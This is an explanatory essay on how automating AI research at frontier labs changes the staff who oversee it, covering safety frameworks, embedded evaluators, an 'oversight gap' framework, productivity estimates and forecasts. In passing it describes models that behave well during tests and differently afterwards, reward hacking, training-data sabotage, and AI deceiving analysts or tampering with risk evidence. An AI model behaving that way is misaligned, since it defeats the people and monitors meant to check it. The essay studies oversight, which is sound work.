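# How automating AI research changes the staff who oversee it

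## Who oversees AI research inside a lab

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called labs, and they already use their best models to help build the next ones. Agents do much of this work. They are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster.

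Labs also employ staff to oversee AI research. These staff test models for dangerous abilities, assess risk, monitor AI agents, do safety research or review research output. Automation gives them more work to check as agents produce more, but AI models have also begun to do part of the checking. How well people can still judge what a lab is building depends on the combined effect of these changes.

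### The stages of research, and the checks in each

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no widely accepted picture of what AI research consists of. The report came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with lab employees, academics and officials. Still, the work can be roughly divided into the four stages given in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) and a fifth, in which the lab decides what to do with the finished model.

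Research starts with choosing what to investigate, such as whether a training technique improves performance or why a model behaves oddly on some test. Computing time is scarce, so experienced researchers debate which ideas deserve it, and this debate is the main check at this stage. AI can already play some part in it. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

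Next, a person or an agent writes and debugs the code for the experiment and collects or generates the data. The usual check is code review, in which a second engineer reads a proposed change (a "pull request") before it is added to the shared codebase. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, so people have to watch it for signs of failure and use rules of thumb to intervene when something looks wrong. Researchers then analyse the results and decide what they mean. Mistakes at this stage affect later work, because the findings of one experiment supply the ideas for the next.

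According to Toner and colleagues, researchers often work with a new model before the public gets it. A lab therefore decides first whether to use a finished model in its own research, and only later whether to release it.

Toner and colleagues also rank the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate. Engineering looks easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. The checks are vaguer for the tasks that look harder to automate. Engineers can test code, although code that passes can still be wrong. Nobody has a test for whether a research programme is heading in a sensible direction. When the report came out in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or for strategy and leadership.

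### The people who do the checking

Job titles differ between labs, and one person can hold several of the roles that follow. Anthropic describes its arrangements in fair detail in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July.

Capability evaluators test what a model can do. They might test whether it could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon, or whether it could replace the lab's own researchers. They have to be somewhat suspicious of their own results, because a model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Alignment researchers study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended, and look for ways to make them do so. At Anthropic, this includes studying the computations inside a model, which is called interpretability, and trying to fool the company's own auditing methods to see whether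 they work.

Other staff monitor what agents do inside the company. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has entries for automatic monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and for monitoring of pull requests. Code reviewers are a much larger and less clearly defined group, since most engineers review code as part of their ordinary work. Reviewing has become a larger part of their job. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and did more directing and reviewing than typing, though the company thinks the increase in code overstates the gain in productivity.

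All these people's findings go into a risk report, a lab's written argument about how dangerous its current models are. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then check the method and evidence for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

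The people with the most authority in a lab are the furthest from the evidence. A chief executive reads a conclusion drawn from an evaluation that someone else designed and code that someone else reviewed. If staff lower down review the work less thoroughly, the report that reaches the chief executive may look the same.

### Safety frameworks and outside evaluators

The policy that governs all this is a safety framework, a lab's published policy that ties safeguards to thresholds of model capability or risk. Anthropic wrote the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have also built on the idea.

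One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns research automation. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly the main cause. Until February 2026, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and introduced the risk reports, which appear every three to six months. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

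Williams and Freund came to favor the new version after a rather negative first reaction, but they still object that it relies largely on self-reporting, because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automation threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk themselves.

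Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing independence. In May 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of research automation in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a survey of how people used the model was too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with close to an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this arrangement by arguing that tests on the final version of a model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the lab is using the model internally, and because many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo has a stake in this,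 since its business is evaluating models, but the argument about timing seems right.

METR staff began working this way at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that followed in November for Apollo and three other organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that the pilot's access looks much narrower than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Even generous access has limits, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it.

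### Automated research and automated oversight

Automation can change both how much work needs checking, as agents take over research, and who checks it, as AI models take over evaluation, monitoring or code review. A lab could have either change without the other. Its agents might write all the code while people read every line, or its people might write the code and leave the reading to an automated reviewer, meaning an AI model that checks code, experiments or agent actions.

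Once AI can automate research, Anthropic plans to log every critical activity in AI development and use AI to analyse the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. In the same part of its policy, Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research and analysis behind risk assessment, and might also be good at deception, so analysts should consider carefully whether AI has tampered with their key evidence. Automated oversight spares people from reading logs they could never get through, but it leaves them the harder job of deciding whether to trust the AI's analysis.

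### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues offer terms for distinguishing these effects. They define an actor's oversight of AI research as the extent to which it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Someone who approves changes without understanding them has some control, but it isn't informed.

*Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, working time and tools. *Oversight achieved* is the oversight that actually happens, which can fall short of capacity because a company wants to save money or people are negligent. The *oversight gap* is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

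Automation can reduce the demand for oversight if agents make fewer errors than people, or increase it if they make more. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents might make more errors because of limited ability, outside sabotage (for example, through poisoned training data) or reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Agents also work faster than people, so more code, experiments and decisions need review each week. If AI progress speeds up, each decision also carries higher stakes, because training the next model could bring a much bigger jump in capability than it does today.

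Automation has more mixed effects on a lab's capacity for oversight. Agents that write code and run experiments free researchers to spend more time on oversight. But researchers may instead use that time to make models more capable, which further increases the demand for oversight, and a company may decide it needs fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to check the work. Automation could also speed up the development of oversight tools that work better or cost less than people do. A lab can also monitor an agent continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with a human employee.

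The capacity to oversee research also depends on how well staff understand it. Agents leave extensive logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, which could make their work easier to audit than a person's. But their errors might be harder to notice and their results harder to follow, for instance if the results rely on new mathematics. Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to spot mistakes. Fast progress adds time pressure, which makes careless decisions more likely.

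Automating research can reduce how much oversight staff do without reducing their ability to do it. For example, people may give instructions to coding agents and never look at what the agents do, even when they have the skill and time to check. Automation could also have effects beyond the company. If a lab needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few others in a position to check them.

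Chan and colleagues describe five ways for the gap to narrow and about eight for it to widen, but the count means little because they don't estimate the size of any of them. They propose fourteen metrics for doing so. Toner and colleagues write that oversight would likely decline as AI does more. They think close human oversight of AI contributions is possible in principle, but researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce, and competition pushes labs to move fast. The two papers seem to disagree most directly about legibility, since one cites the rich records that agents leave and the other predicts less output that humans can read. Both could be right, because staff may not have time to read a complete log.

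Nobody can put a single number on the oversight gap for a whole lab, partly because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. For a small team, the gap can be measured in hours. For example, suppose four engineers maintain the software a lab uses to test its models, and each has ten hours a week for code review, or 40 hours in total. Before the team used agents, it produced 40 changes a week, and each took an hour to review carefully. If agents triple the output and each review still takes an hour, the team needs 120 hours a week for review, 80 more than it has.

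| Situation (hours per week) | Demand | Capacity | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Output triples | 120 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Output triples and the team skips a quarter of its review time | 120 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Output triples and an automated reviewer checks 60 changes as well as a person would | 120 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| The same, but the automated reviewer matches a person on only 30 of the 60 | 120 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

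These numbers are invented, and less pessimistic ones are easy to find. If the agents' changes were clean enough to review in 20 minutes each, demand would fall back to 40 hours and the gap would close. But in the second row, two thirds of the necessary checking doesn't happen, even though nobody has left the team or become careless. The team couldn't distinguish the last two rows from its records, which would show 100 of 120 changes reviewed in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody would have to recheck a sample of the automated reviewer's work by hand, using time from the same 40 hours.

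## How much AI research is done by AI, and what is forecast

The amount of work oversight staff must check depends first on how much of the research AI agents now do. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own staff with their own data. Lines of code and hours of agent time are the easiest to count, and both have risen steeply. It is harder to tell whether research has sped up nearly as much. The best public evidence on research speed comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026.

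### Counting code and agent time

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have quoted figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, partly because some of the remaining lines were auto-generated rather than written by people.

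However, who wrote the code doesn't reliably show who did the thinking. An engineer may write none of the code for a change but still specify it, reject Claude's first two attempts and accept the third.

Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, but gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The 2024 baseline makes more sense, because output per engineer stayed flat until the end of that year and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it. Most of the rise is recent. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

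Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were presumably worth having, but they did not save four years of research time, because no one would have spent that long on them.

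OpenAI has published a different measure, the time that agents spend running. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and notes that it includes agents launched by other agents and many running at once. An agent that spends five hours on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that spends five hours solving the problem, and a faster model could lower the total while doing the same work.

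Use is also very uneven. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so the increase is not due to agents alone.

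OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January 2026 most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and produce. A decision about which experiment to run may fit in a sentence, so this measure could understate agents' influence over planning by a good deal.

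In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a lab divides up its computing power. For the first, Anthropic's index showed the share of work that Claude "leads" rising to 26% in August. This measure comes closer to showing who is in charge, but whether Claude led a piece of work is much more a matter of judgement than how many lines it wrote, and Claude had a part in the rating.

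### How well agents do the work

Both labs also track how often their agents succeed. At Anthropic, a Claude model reads the record of each coding session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates the job would normally take two to three days.

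Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in this measure. A more important problem for oversight is that people correct an agent only when they notice a mistake, so a user who has stopped checking will leave a record with no corrections. The judge might catch some of these cases, but it works from the same record.

OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them and used an AI classifier to decide which had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 in several of these groups. Agents still needed a lot of steering. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for a success rate, but research has many such tasks, and human judgement of the result matters most in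 them.

AI agents do best when someone else has set the goal. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions against expecting a 52-fold speed-up in a real training run, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

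The ability to choose a goal, or even the next step, is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real sessions from January to March 2026 when a person working with Claude had taken a detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the person's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview won 64%.

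The test includes only moments when the person is known to have gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the person's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% on detours and 20% on strong moves, a model would match people overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were detours. The low win rate on the second set is some evidence that the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a useful comparison of the two models, because both faced the same moments.

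### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose a researcher's projects each take eight hours of coding and eight hours of other work, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, a project takes nine hours instead of sixteen, and the researcher completes about 1.8 times as many. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole.

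However, this researcher would also write only 1.8 times as much code, while Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much. The engineers must be writing far more code for each unit of other work, so the question is how much the extra code is worth.

Kwa tried to answer this in July 2026 with a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, research output is the quantity of code to the power β multiplied by the quantity of other work to the power 1 − β. Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the other work stays constant and the code grows by a factor *M*, the output of each researcher grows by a factor

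*U* = *M*^β.

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values people found reasonable when asked. With that value, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as much research per person.

This formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can substitute for other work. Kwa relaxes it by adding a parameter, σ, which is low if code and other work are needed together and high if one can easily replace the other. For each value of σ, Kwa works out what must have happened for code output to rise eightfold.

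| Substitutability (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because people would move nearly all their time into coding. The stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ cancels out almost exactly when code output has grown about 7.4 times.

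The choice of β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, matters much more, and Kwa says it is quite uncertain. The same formula gives 1.9 times as much research per person if that share was 30%, and 4.3 times as much if it was 70%.

A more serious difficulty is that a line of code written in 2026 may be worth less than one written in 2024. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the most important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code. In a randomised METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. If the true factor at Anthropic were 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, the eightfold increase would shrink to a factor of 4.4 and the gain per researcher to about two. Kwa doubts that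 longer code explains more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times the baseline.

AI also writes code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. People may also code more because it has become more fun. One reader who responded to Kwa's post could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before.

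Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, and gives 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. The estimate could also be too low, since it assumes that AI helps only with code.

Even if Kwa is right about individual researchers, the lab as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make the lab about 1.8 times faster. With the correction for wordiness, the lab would be only 1.4 or 1.5 times faster. This is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 estimate that AI's effect on its overall progress was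 "well short of" a doubling.

An eightfold rise in code might correspond to a lab working less than twice as fast, but the people who have to read the code would still have eight times as much to read.

### Asking staff how much faster they are

Labs can also ask their staff how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

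There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with the tools, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with them. But experienced users have the problem too. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report partly because it had struggled to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. A new trial would give better evidence, but METR found that developers were by now too attached to AI for one to be possible.

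Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects the fourfold estimate and suggests about 1.55 instead, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. These figures measure "serial labor acceleration", which is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to have the same effect. The post also guesses that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 some months later.

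These outside estimates are also guesses, and the Redwood post describes its own as low in both confidence and precision. Still, the gap between 1.5 and 4 is large for a quantity that bears on whether a lab has crossed a threshold in its safety framework. Self-reported figures have since risen. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

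### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, rather than how much faster people work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept compensation for such work.

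METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate is uncertain and would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The old rate was not slow for the field. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that the best score across all developers had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline period.

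The estimate depends a good deal on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. Mowshowitz thinks the more recent internal models rule out that reading, and they raise the estimate from an earlier 1.7 to 1.9. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The 1.4 figure might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

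METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Taken literally, this would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025. The 80% is the hardest figure for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

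Bot Mutiny lists other redacted material that METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence may not be conclusive, since METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly unsure about it. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any view on the matter.

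METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict therefore reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

It listed several ways the estimate could be wrong. For instance, the historical rate might have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that further improvement is hard to see. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on messier ones. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

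Even with these caveats, this is much better evidence than a poll, because METR doesn't work for Anthropic, saw the internal data, and measured the models rather than people's impressions of themselves. Anthropic's safety framework also sets its threshold for AI-driven acceleration at a doubling. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. In an amended securities filing of November 10, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models.

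### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has really doubled Anthropic's progress, its effect on the company's researchers must be much larger than a factor of two.

Models improve through more computing power for training and better methods for using it. AI has sped up only the methods, so to double overall progress, methods would have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra settles on a factor of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power hasn't grown any faster, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up faster. Cotra thinks researchers might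 now need to be about ten times as fast to keep up the new pace for several months.

Cotra asks the reader to imagine every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having a team of ten, because ten people can't do a job ten times as fast if one step depends on the result of another.

This is far from the factor of 3.5 that Kwa thought would double the pace of research. Part of the difference is that Kwa used data for the spring of 2026 and Cotra used data running into the autumn, when Anthropic had better models, but most of it comes from their assumptions. Kwa's rule of thumb uses nearly the same balance between labour and computing power as Cotra's second step, but leaves out the first step, about training compute, and the third, about ideas getting harder to find.

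Cotra notes that a factor of ten fits surprisingly well with the twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff report. The match provides some support, but less than it appears to, because staff have overestimated their speed in the past and Cotra considers much higher or lower values plausible. A range that wide would have matched many possible answers.

### Forecasts

OpenAI has the clearest public targets of any lab. In the autumn of 2025 it set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that it had done so. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is consistent with the finding that people had to intervene in most successful tasks of four to eight hours, but only because "under human direction" allows for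 a lot of intervention.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it reports strong progress towards it. It has not defined the researcher as precisely as the intern. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its measurements of code and agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's time.

Anthropic offers scenarios instead of dates. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because AI's research judgement does not improve with more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic includes this scenario for completeness but thinks it unlikely, since every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same kind of curve.

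In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work, while people still set directions and judge results. Anthropic believes the world is probably heading toward this scenario. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, though the parts of the process that haven't sped up would still limit the pace.

The third scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace would then depend on computing power, or on how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to use it. Anthropic is least certain about how the alignment problem would develop in this scenario. Models might discover better solutions than people have, or today's rare misbehaviour might compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

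The debate over the second and third scenarios is mostly about research judgement. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce it. But it argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. Judgement may also turn out to be something that models are bad at initially and later learn, as explaining jokes was. Anthropic's main evidence for this is the rise from 51% to 64% on the 129 detours, which is weak support for a forecast about running a whole research programme.

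Other forecasts extrapolate the recent trends and give earlier dates. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Cotra finds that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both projections assume that the trends continue, and the automation data covers a short period and depends on a judgement about what counts as Claude leading.

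Recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. The length of software tasks that models can complete has also been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

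Experts at a workshop that Toner and colleagues convened in July 2025 disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. Some saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop nevertheless concluded that highly automated research, much faster progress and extremely dangerous systems were plausible enough to justify immediate preparation. METR's findings make the mundane view harder to defend, at least as a description of Anthropic in late 2026. They don't settle whether the acceleration will continue, and Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that bears most directly on that question.

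In both the second and third scenarios, people do a growing share of the checking. In the third, Anthropic expects staff to shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that AI systems run. Its engineers already face an early form of this problem, because they can't review code as fast as Claude can write it.

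## When output grows faster than people can review it

By June 2026, human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic because the company was producing so much more code. The problem extended beyond engineering, as staff who worked with highly capable models were coming up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, whose formula shows how much review can delay everything else and why a lab might be tempted to review less.

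### Review as a speed limit

Let *r* be the share of working time that people spent on review before they had agents, and let *s* be the factor by which agents speed up everything else. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*).

The denominator is the time a project takes now divided by the time it used to take. Review still takes a share *r* of the old time, and everything else takes 1/*s* as long as before.

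Suppose a project used to take ten hours, two of them for review, so *r* is 0.2. If agents do the other eight hours of work eight times as fast, that work takes one hour and the whole project takes three, which is 3.3 times as fast as before. Even if agents did their part instantly, the two hours of review would remain, so the project could not run more than five times as fast.

| Review | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
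|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 hours (no agents) | 10 hours | none |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3.3 times |
| 2 hours | 6 minutes | 2.1 hours | 4.8 times |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 times |
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 6.7 times |

Once agents are fast, cutting review time shortens a project more than making the agents even faster. Making them ten times faster would bring the project down from 3 hours to 2.1, while halving the review would bring it down to 2. Skipping an hour of review now shortens the project by a third, compared with a tenth before agents.

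The formula also gives the same result whether reviewers halve their time by using better tools or by skimming. A manager who looks only at how fast projects finish couldn't tell the difference either.

In practice an agent can start the next project while the last one waits for review, so it doesn't have to sit idle, but the reviewer's time still limits how many projects get finished. Someone who works 40 hours a week and needs two hours to review each project can review 20 a week. That is five times the four they could finish before agents, and any projects beyond 20 pile up unreviewed.

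The 20% is only an illustration. Chan and colleagues propose that labs track how researchers divide their time, which would help to supply a real figure. But the same arithmetic suggests that Anthropic's engineers already spend less time reviewing each line of code than they used to. They now merge eight times as much code. If review once took a fifth of their time, and each line still took as long to check, review alone would now fill 160% of the working week. Each line could still get as much of their time as before only if review used to take an eighth of the week or less.

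Some of that could be harmless, because AI tends to write longer code and padding is quick to read. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes before they merge, so people may feel able to leave some checking to it.

### Reading less

Some lab staff say they no longer read all of the models' output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read the first copy's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

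They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who in July 2026 described a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI. At the third step, people manage by exception, stepping in only when something looks wrong. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Cherny said Anthropic was at the third step and "pushing toward 4". These are individuals' remarks, and other teams at the same companies may well work differently.

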